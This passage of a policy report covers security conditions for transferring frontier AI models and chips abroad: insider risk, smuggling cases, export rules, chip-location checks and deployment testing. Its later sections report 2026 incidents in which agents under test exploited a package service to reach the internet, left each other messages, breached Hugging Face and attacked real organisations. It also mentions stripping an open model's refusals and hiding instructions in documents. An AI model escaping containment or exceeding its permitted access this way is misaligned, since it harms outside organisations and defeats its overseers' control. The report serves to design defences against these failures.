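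A two-person rule reduces the risk further. If each of 20 people has the same 0.5% chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that two or more try in the same year is about 0.4%, and those two would also have to be on duty together. This calculation assumes that people act independently, which may not hold if one thief recruits a colleague or if a careless partner approves whatever appears on the screen. The assumption fails entirely if the recipient's government orders both people to cooperate.

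According to an American defence study that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. A recipient should therefore give staff an easy way to report concerns about colleagues, including a way to report a senior official to somebody outside the organisation. This is harder to arrange in a ministry where that official also controls promotions.

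Contractors make the rules harder to apply. At SL3 no outside service may have access to the weights, and at SL4 outsiders may not enter the protected area either. Taken literally, these rules would stop the agency's security firm from doing much of its job. They would arguably forbid the transfer itself too, since the agency is an outsider to the developer. But RAND lists deployment at another organisation's premises among the settings it considered, so the sensible reading is that the recipient takes the developer's place and must keep its own outsiders away from the weights.

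The security firm's engineers in the example need to send requests and read answers, but not to enter the machine room, change the software around the weights or hold a key. The agency can give them accounts in a low tier and reserve the higher tiers for a few of its own officials. The technicians who repair the servers are a greater problem, because they work directly on the machines. Under the SL5 draft, a custodian would have to escort them throughout the visit, and the site would log everything they did.

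Foreign staff are harder to vet than local ones. A government can check criminal records and bank accounts at home, but it may learn little about ten years an engineer spent abroad. Each side also has reason to distrust the other's vetting. The provider cannot see the recipient's files on its officials, and the recipient will regard the provider's visiting engineers as foreigners with access to a sensitive site. The two sides could agree to require each engineer to pass both sides' checks, or to have the host escort all visitors. Escorts are simpler and do not depend on records that neither government is likely to share.

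### What developers promise

Several leading developers have published policies that tie the strength of their security to their models' abilities. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found that these policies differ notably, including in when each developer tightens its security and what measures it then takes. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on various standards, from general catalogues of computer security to the RAND levels. A recipient told to match the developer's own security would therefore face different requirements depending on the developer. None of the published commitments was legally binding.

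In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third tier of protection to a model for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. That tier was meant mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, so it was roughly comparable to SL3. Anthropic did not claim that it would stop the most capable states. The company's policy at the time also required it to document how a model would meet the standard in a partner's data centre, where the safeguards might differ.

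This duty applied to Anthropic, and a partner that hosts the model is bound only by its contract. A provider should therefore write the security requirements into the contract. A general reference to the developer's policy is risky because developers revise their policies, which may leave the recipient with a weaker duty than both sides intended. The developer's own security level is a reasonable minimum for the recipient, but it can be too low if the developer never planned for the states that spy on the recipient.

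### What other industries show about verification

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards in fields such as nuclear power, electricity, health care and card payments. They found that every such system needs an organisation with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and consequences for failure. Weakness in any of these tended to leave gaps in security.

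One careless recipient can compromise weights that other recipients also hold, much as one careless power company can endanger the whole grid. The electricity industry relied for years on voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow, until a 2005 law allowed the industry body to impose penalties. A provider that transfers a model to a foreign ministry has no such law to enforce its requirements, so it has to rely on the contract and on the ministry's wish to receive the next model.

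Verification failed in several ways. The American office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose sharply, and at one point it had only 60 investigators. An official review in 2024 found its audits too narrow to show whether electronic records were safe. In card payments, some automated scanners repeatedly missed known flaws in companies' systems, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The federal programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not approved. The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than ten years.

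A provider with ten recipients could easily repeat these mistakes. It needs enough inspectors to visit every site, and it should test its scanning tools on a system with known flaws before trusting a clean result. It also has to allow time for inspections in the delivery schedule, or someone will be tempted to switch the model on before the inspections are finished. The requirements need a review date, given how much has changed since 2024.

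The study is better evidence of how checks fail than of which checks work. Mitch and colleagues could not say which system produced the best security, because organisations publish little about their own performance. They looked only at American examples, and few of the people they interviewed were current employees of AI companies. For the riskiest developers, they outline a system combining inspections, regular risk reports, protection for whistleblowers and attacks by independent government testers. A provider could ask a recipient for similar measures, although a ministry may refuse to let foreign testers attack a classified network.

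A test with a dummy file might be easier to accept. At SL4, RAND would have both software and human testers try to extract information from the protected machines. Before delivering the weights, the provider could send a file of random numbers as large as the weights, and the recipient's own testers could try to extract it while the provider's staff watched. If the testers succeeded, the site would have failed the test without putting the model at risk, and both sides would know which gap to close.

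## Conditions for transferring chips and data centres

When a provider supplies computers without a model, the most important parts are the accelerators, and a large order includes tens of thousands of them.

In some ways chips are easier to control than weights. Each chip has a serial number and needs space, power and cooling, so an inspector can count them. Smugglers who take 100 chips out of 10,000 gain 1% of the computing power and the owner can see that chips are missing, whereas a thief who copies a weights file gets the whole model and nothing is missing. But a chip will run any model its user loads, and the user can be on another continent. A barred customer could therefore use a data centre's chips over the internet while every chip is still in place.

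| Risk | Condition on the recipient | How the provider checks |
|---|---|---|
| Resale or smuggling | Keep the chips at a named site and move none without permission | Counts, surprise visits, location signals |
| Remote use by barred customers | Identify customers and their owners, and refuse barred ones | Customer lists compared with bills and usage records |
| Training of models the provider would not permit | Limit computing power per customer, and seek approval for large training runs | Usage reports, audits of large jobs |
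| Theft of hosted weights | Meet the security level that the most valuable weights on site need | Attack tests, remote attestation |

### Resale and smuggling

Smuggled chips often leave the United States as apparently legal exports. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a Californian computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), he allegedly told manufacturers that the buyers were in Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no licence, and then had freight companies send the servers on to China. One order, for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, was worth about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million buys roughly 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server holds eight.

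Site visits can fail to detect diverted servers, as can paperwork checks. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a case involving the American server maker Super Micro, whose compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw dummy machines and that the real ones had already gone to China. The indictment also describes a December 2025 recording in which Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, and his associates use a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers shortly before US officials were due to inspect the servers. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

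Manufacturers' staff may also take part in smuggling. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached China. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In May 2026 the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Court cases are good evidence of how smugglers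 work, but a poor basis for estimating how many chips they move, because the cases cover only the schemes that investigators found and most of the allegations are still unproven.

The Super Micro case suggests that inspectors could count chips more reliably by requiring each one to prove its identity with its built-in key, as in remote attestation. A dummy chip would fail this check even if it carried a genuine chip's sticker. Extracting keys from genuine chips is possible but much harder than moving stickers.

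Inspectors can test a random sample of servers instead of every one. If 5% of a site's servers are missing or fake, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1% are, the chance falls to 45%, and inspectors need a sample of about 300 to get back to 95%. This assumes that the recipient cannot bring in working servers from elsewhere, so inspectors should arrive with little warning and visit all of its sites at once.

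Smuggling schemes need brokers, warehouse staff and drivers, who can report what inspectors miss. Senator Rounds's bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected.

### Remote use by barred customers

The United States tightened its rules on renting access to advanced chips in November 2026, because companies that cannot buy the chips can rent them instead. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

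The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

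To comply, exporters depend on the data centre's customer checks. The operator has to find out who owns or controls each customer and whom the customer is working for. A company from an unrestricted country counts towards the threshold if it trains models for a Chinese one, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the barred use. An operator that keeps poor records may therefore be unable to buy more chips.

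If a data centre starts serving barred customers above the threshold after its chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence for the chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Chips used only to rank or recommend products and content, as in online shops, are exempt.

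A Chinese company cannot avoid the limit by splitting work between connected sites, because the rule counts all "linked data centres" that operate as one together. But it could apparently rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unrelated operators. Each operator would see only its own sales, so only a government that collects reports from all of them could notice the total.

The legal position of older rental deals is uncertain. BIS, the export-control office, says its existing rules already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable.

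### Training that the provider would not permit

The threshold of 750 chips restricts training a model much more than running one. In the earlier calculation, the reference model took about 10²⁵ operations to train if it was a mixture of experts. If 750 H100s run at 40% of their maximum speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would need about 13 months to train this model. If all the model's parameters were active, training would take about 20 times as long.

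Running the finished model needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory, or 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, so 750 chips could hold 46 copies. Fine-tuning is also well within the limit, since Nvidia's recipe for a smaller Mistral model used 32 chips. A customer below the limit could remove an open model's refusals and use it for large numbers of cyberattacks. A provider worried about misuse has to add its own conditions, such as a lower limit for customers it knows little about or a duty to report certain uses.

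Auditors checking for forbidden training need to know what the chips are doing. Belfield proposes that the largest data centres send auditors detailed but anonymised usage reports. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, which protects customers' secrets but also means the auditor cannot distinguish forbidden training from permitted work. The challenges are therefore probably most useful for testing the operator's reports. If hundreds of chips reported as idle fail to answer for weeks, the auditor has grounds to demand the records.

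### Theft of hosted weights

A data centre that rents out chips may soon hold other companies' model weights. It then needs the same protection as any other site holding those weights, at a level based on who is likely to try to steal them. The chip supplier often cannot know this level when it supplies the chips, because customers decide later what to run. The supply contract should therefore require the operator to notify the provider and pass a security assessment before hosting a closed frontier model.

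A chip licence may not cover the security of model weights. The November 2026 rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export-control category for model weights. A developer that places its model in a foreign data centre now has to rely mainly on its hosting contract to set security requirements, and on attack tests to check whether the operator meets them.

### The US validated end-user programme

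The fullest published set of conditions comes from a programme that no longer exists. In October 2024 the US government began offering foreign data centres the status of "validated end user", which let them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The rule appears in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An applicant had to submit:

- a list of its current and potential customers, and any ties to organisations on US blacklists
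- its plans for guarding the building, vetting staff, logging access and reporting incidents
- an estimate of how much computing power each type of use would need
- its plan for keeping banned suppliers and equipment out

The applicant's government also had to give assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. If US agencies approved the application, a letter set out what the data centre could receive and on what conditions. The operator had to accept inspections by American officials and could move chips only between its own approved sites. Every six months it had to report its inventory, when each delivery arrived and who received it, how it was using the computing power, and who its customers were.

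These requirements address all four risks, but they rely heavily on the operator's honesty. Six months is also long enough to move chips abroad and replace them with dummies. The AI Diffusion Rule split the programme in two in January 2025, and the November 2026 rule removed it. A provider can still copy the programme's conditions into a contract, preferably with more frequent reports and some unannounced visits.

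### Microsoft, G42 and the Gulf

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024. The two companies signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to both governments, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. The board seat gave Microsoft an inside view of G42 that an ordinary supplier lacks. The agreement's full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the customer checks or inspection rights are.

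In November 2025, Microsoft said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under earlier licences, and that new licences from September allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. An inspector cannot check these figures just by counting chips, because a single newer chip counts as several A100s. A licence should state the actual number of each type of chip.

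Later that month the US government allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. It said both had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them. The orders are large, but small compared with the Gulf's plans. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt data centre as part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, one gigawatt supports 500,000 chips, and G42's 35,000 would use 7% of that power.

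In July 2026 the United States created a list of approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates that can receive advanced chips without individual licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists UAE government agencies, certain American AI companies and two local companies. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers each company's ability to comply with the rules and its compliance record, and it has an export-control officer in the country.

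The two local companies are G42 and its affiliate Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. Under the rule, they will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. Approval does not override other controls on use, so an approved company still cannot freely rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

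According to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*, the final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but buyers and intermediaries need not be. This leaves a gap, since smugglers have allegedly diverted chips between the seller and the declared recipient. A provider should insist on knowing the identity of everyone who handles the shipment and confirm that it arrives at the site.

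A company's nationality also matters in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where chips have needed a licence since November 2026 because of the risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American parent company is easier to prosecute, but its nationality is little evidence of who guards the building or who rents the machines.

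| Arrangement | Published number of chips | Customer checks | Reports and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated end users, 2024–2026 | Set in each approval letter | Full list, before approval and every six months | Half-yearly inventory; US inspections |
| Microsoft in the UAE, 2025 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s, then 60,400 more | Full terms not public | Full terms not public |
| G42 and Humain licences, 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | Not published | Required, but details not published |
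| UAE approved list, 2026 | No general limit stated | All end users must be approved | US officer in the country; other controls on use still apply |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A provider can check a chip's approximate location without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server.

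A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because the recipient cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy or that the recipient delayed it. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the safe limit is 1,500 kilometres if a smuggler has a radio link.

Whether this is precise enough depends on geography. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away, and the more distant Chinese mainland, but the same reply to a server in Bangkok doesn't rule out China, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is only a little over 800 kilometres away. In Bangkok, the provider would need a stricter time limit, or several servers in different places to narrow down the area.

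The method cannot show who is using a chip or what the chip is running, and a thief who extracts a chip's key could put it in another device near the server. A chip that is switched off or has no outside connection cannot respond. The contract should therefore specify how often each chip must respond and allow an inspection if it doesn't. On classified networks, verification would have to rely mainly on inspections.

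### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some form of tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic audits at the recipient's site would count as one. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a recipient could prepare for each visit. The hair-dryer recording supports this objection.

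The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

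Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. It would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department would have to decide how strict the checks should be.

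Nvidia has since acted before the law required it to. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits. This should help with customers that keep the software running, but a provider still needs the right to visit when a chip stops reporting.

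## Running the model safely

A recipient with a guarded building and enough chips still has to turn the model file into a working service. Its staff verify the file, install it, test it, connect the safeguards and give a few users access before opening the model to everyone else. The less control the provider keeps, the more of this work the recipient has to do. Even experienced organisations get it wrong. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during security tests because the people running the tests had left out basic controls.

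### Verifying and installing the file

Before delivery, the provider computes a fingerprint of the weights, like the one used in remote attestation, and signs it with a private key. The recipient verifies the signature and checks that the file it received has the same fingerprint. At one gigabyte per second, computing the fingerprint takes about 17 minutes for the reference model. The public key should arrive separately, for example with a visiting engineer, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably also replace a key that travels with it.

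The signature should also cover the files that set the model's vocabulary and default instructions, and the program that runs the model. An attacker could change the model's behaviour through any of these without touching the weights. A valid signature proves only that the recipient has what the provider sent, so a flaw in the provider's copy would pass the check.

The model file typically reaches an isolated network on an encrypted drive. Every later patch, filter update and replacement model has to arrive the same way, so the recipient needs a permanent procedure for importing files.

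Los Alamos, the American nuclear-weapons laboratory, has installed a frontier model on such a network. Its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model by 28 August 2025, for research on subjects such as plutonium ageing (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The project began in January, when OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The laboratory planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

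Staff had already run Venado for unclassified science, which probably helped because they knew the machine before they moved it and added the model. The agreement allowed for a newer model than o1, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the laboratory announced that o3 was running. A recipient with an isolated network should expect to run a somewhat older model and agree in advance on how it will receive replacements.

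The Los Alamos announcement is partly publicity, and it does not explain how the weights reached the machine, whether local staff can read them, or what tests were run beforehand. It does show that an experienced laboratory could go from agreement to operation in about seven months. Los Alamos already had a classified network, a working relationship with OpenAI and 2,560 accelerators, so a ministry that starts with none of these will need longer.

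### How much one machine can do

The reference model barely fits on one standard server with eight accelerators. If each accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H200 does, the server has 1,128 gigabytes in total. Loading the model takes 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for live requests. Mistral Large 4, which is slightly larger at about 1,050 gigabytes, would leave about 78.

The machine needs this spare memory to store intermediate results for every token in a request, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The amount per token depends on the model's design. If it is 100 kilobytes, and the program that runs the model takes up 28 gigabytes, the remaining 100 gigabytes can hold results for one million tokens, shared among all current users.

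| Type of request | Tokens per request | Requests that fit at once |
|---|---|---|
| A question with a short answer | 2,000 | 500 |
| Analysis of a 30-page report | 20,000 | 50 |
| A search for flaws in a large program | 200,000 | 5 |

These are upper limits, since the machine would slow down well before it had 500 users. A tax office that asks short questions might manage with one machine, but the cyber-defence agency in the earlier example could run only five long searches at a time. The agency should therefore state how long its typical requests are, as well as how many staff it has, when it orders hardware.

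### Spares and staff on call

The model is spread over all eight accelerators, so if one fails, the whole machine stops. Suppose each accelerator works 99.5% of the time, allowing for repairs. All eight are then working 0.995⁸, or about 96%, of the time, so the machine is down for about 14 days a year. If the agency has a second machine and either one can carry the load, both are down at once for about 14 hours a year.

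An agency that needs two machines at busy times gains just as much from a spare. With exactly two, it is short of capacity for the equivalent of 28 days a year. A third machine reduces this to less than two days. The agency would also want a fourth for testing updates before they reach the live service.

This calculation assumes that machines fail independently. A power cut or a faulty update can stop all of them at once, and the usual protection is a second site with its own power. But keeping model weights at a second site gives thieves another place to attack. The agency might do better to keep all its machines in one well-guarded building, with backup power, and store a less capable open model elsewhere for emergencies.

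Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each employee covers about 35 of them after holidays, illness and training. Two posts, one for infrastructure and one for security, take about ten. Having staff on call at home costs less, but if the network is classified, they may have to drive to the site before they can read an alert.

The provider can lend people for some of this work.

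| Role | What the provider can supply | What the recipient must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Instructions, engineers for the first weeks | Technicians who can enter the machine room at any hour |
| Security | Advice, staff to attack the site as a test | Control of accounts, the network boundary and vetting |
| Evaluation | General tests and the scores to expect | Tests in the local language, for the actual task |
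| Incident response | Experts on the model, corrected versions | Someone on site who can stop the model immediately |
| Legal authority | Authority over its own contract only | Officials who can approve uses, order a shutdown and notify victims |

Legal authority is the role the provider can help with least. If the agency wants the model to probe a hospital's network for weaknesses, someone with the legal power to permit it must do so, and a foreign company lacks that power. In a small organisation one person may fill two roles, but the manager whose project depends on the model should not be the only person who can switch it off.

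### Acceptance tests

Both sides agree on acceptance tests before delivery, and the installation must pass them before anyone uses it for real work. The first test checks whether the model performs as well as it did on the provider's machines. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the answers will not match word for word, and testers have to compare scores instead. If the model scored 90% for the provider, a faithful copy should score between about 88% and 92% on a test of 1,000 questions, 19 times out of 20. With only 100 questions, the range widens to 84% to 96%, so a damaged copy could still pass.

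To check the service, testers next run as many long requests as the agency expects at its busiest time, then disconnect one machine and see whether the others take over. They time how long the night shift takes to stop the model. Once the safeguards are running, testers also send forbidden requests and check that the filter blocks and records them.

If the model will act as an agent, running commands and using other programs, its containment needs a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before every evaluation, they should confirm that the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, has no internet access. Before the first run, they should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, telling it to stop and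 report if it succeeds. They should have people watch closely throughout and, ideally, place a second sandbox around the first. A recipient could adopt these rules almost unchanged.

Passing such tests is still limited evidence about a model's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that its own pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the 2026 incidents. It has since added a hacking exercise with a deliberately misconfigured environment and no permitted solution, to see what the model does when it cannot succeed honestly. A recipient can also run an exercise like this. But a ministry with a few weeks for testing may miss a problem that the developer missed, so it should choose barriers that hold even if the model misbehaves.

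### Why safeguards do not come with the file

Filters, account checks and monitoring run outside the weights, so somebody has to install them separately at the recipient's site. They can change a model's behaviour a great deal. After its July 2026 breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The company was testing its own products after the event, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. A recipient who gets only the weights gets none of these protections, so the model's good record as a commercial product is poor evidence of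 how it will behave in a ministry's own software.

Safeguards also have to cover every route to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations. Staff then read the 62 high-risk ones that could not be attributed to its own teams or authorised testing, plus a sample of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A recipient can look for such gaps by sending a harmless test request through every route each day and checking that the filter blocks it and raises an alert.

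Filters need tuning to the recipient's languages. A filter trained mostly on English examples may miss a dangerous request in another language, or in a mixture of two, and may block harmless ones. Suppose staff send 10,000 requests a day and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them. Reviewing these 100 false alarms at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. If the error rate in the local language is 5%, review takes about 83 hours a day, and the reviewers will probably stop reading carefully. Native speakers should write the test requests, including slang and technical terms, and repeat the tests after each update.

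A standard filter would block much of the cyber-defence agency's legitimate work. The agency needs looser rules for the engineers who search for flaws and normal rules for everyone else, so the filter must identify each user. Somebody also has to update the filter as users find new ways around it. On an isolated network, those updates arrive on a physical drive, so the agency and the provider should agree on how often to deliver them.

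### The containment failures of 2026

The most serious failure happened at OpenAI, which was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran without the usual safeguards, in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. The agents could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, through a shared login. From May, agents in various training and test runs left each other messages on Artifactory. They also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

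OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 22 days after the first alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

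The main missing control was a rule requiring someone to stop a run when they cannot explain an alarm. Leaders responsible for incidents also did not know about the agents' messages or grasp their importance. Under OpenAI's new plan, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the earlier failure was partly one of judgement, and a faster alert does not help if the person who receives it carries on.

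Technical barriers were missing too. Shared logins let one agent's discovery benefit the others, and agents could get around the network restrictions through a single supporting service. The difficulty of the tasks added to the problem, because an agent that can't finish its task is more likely to look for a forbidden way to do so. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent could also get stuck in ordinary use and respond the same way, for example if a server it needs is offline.

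Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models had not escaped. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing firm where the tests took place, although the models had been told there was none. In one run, a model published a malicious software package, which then ran on 15 real systems.

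Nobody checked every network path before the tests or watched the logs during them. The instructions did not define which systems the models could attack. According to a letter to Anthropic on U.S. Rep. Casar's website, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Live monitoring could have revealed the open connection much sooner.

Other developers had the same problem at the same firm, Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that Irregular had inadvertently given a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In a case separate from the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said a model had attacked a real website because Irregular's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Both cases lacked a check that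 the test environment was closed off from the internet.

Irregular attributed the incidents to "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, but it also argued that fully testing a model's cyber abilities requires internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for common standards on such access. Another case seems to make the need for standards clear. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Anthropic's Mythos 5 to the internet for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. An operator that deliberately gives a model internet access therefore needs a way to detect and stop actions outside the agreed limits.

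### What this means for less experienced recipients

OpenAI failed to contain a model, but a ministry's task may be easier. The laboratories had turned off safeguards and were running difficult hacking exercises thousands of times, whereas an office assistant with its filters on and no ability to run commands has far fewer ways to cause harm. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. The failures at Irregular support this to some extent, since an organisation doesn't need a research laboratory to check whether a machine can reach the internet.

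This argument is less reassuring for the cyber-defence agency, which wants the abilities that caused the trouble, with looser filters, on networks that contain real hospitals and power stations. Anthropic is preparing further rules for partners that use Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards, so it evidently considers their situation similar to that of the testers. The agency also depends on a contractor and a data-centre operator, and at Irregular a misunderstanding between two specialist companies left a connection open. The agency should therefore name one person to confirm each boundary by testing it, not by accepting another party's word.

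Restricting a model's permissions limits the damage when it does something unexpected. Each agent should have its own login, with access only to the systems its task requires, and should need human approval for changes that are hard to undo. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules for agents' permissions third in importance among their priorities for AI security, and incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness. The failures of 2026 support both recommendations.

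The recipient can then widen access in stages.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Engineers and testers | Work on invented data, with no outside connection | All acceptance tests passed |
| Pilot | About 20 trained staff | Answer questions, but not run commands | Alerts reviewed on time, one successful shutdown drill |
| Supervised work | The pilot group and the contractor's engineers | Act on a copy of a network, then on the real one with approval for each action | No unexplained action outside the agreed limits |
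| Routine use | All approved staff | Carry out listed low-risk actions without approval | Access narrows again after an incident or a major update |

A pilot with no serious failures is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If a recipient sees no serious failure in *n* tasks, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 tasks without a serious failure, the rate could still be 1%, or ten failures a day for an agency that runs 1,000 tasks daily. Anthropic found its incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A pilot would need around 70,000 similar runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The pilot will be too small to show that the model never tries anything dangerous, so the decision to widen access should depend mainly on whether the barriers and the shutdown procedure work.

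### Additional conditions for military recipients

A defence ministry needs tests for the exact use it plans. A model that scores well on general questions may do badly with poor radio transcripts, regional dialects or outdated maps. An enemy may also try to deceive the model, for example by hiding instructions in a document it is likely to read. The ministry should run its tests under these conditions, with its own data, and repeat them if it wants to use the model for something new.

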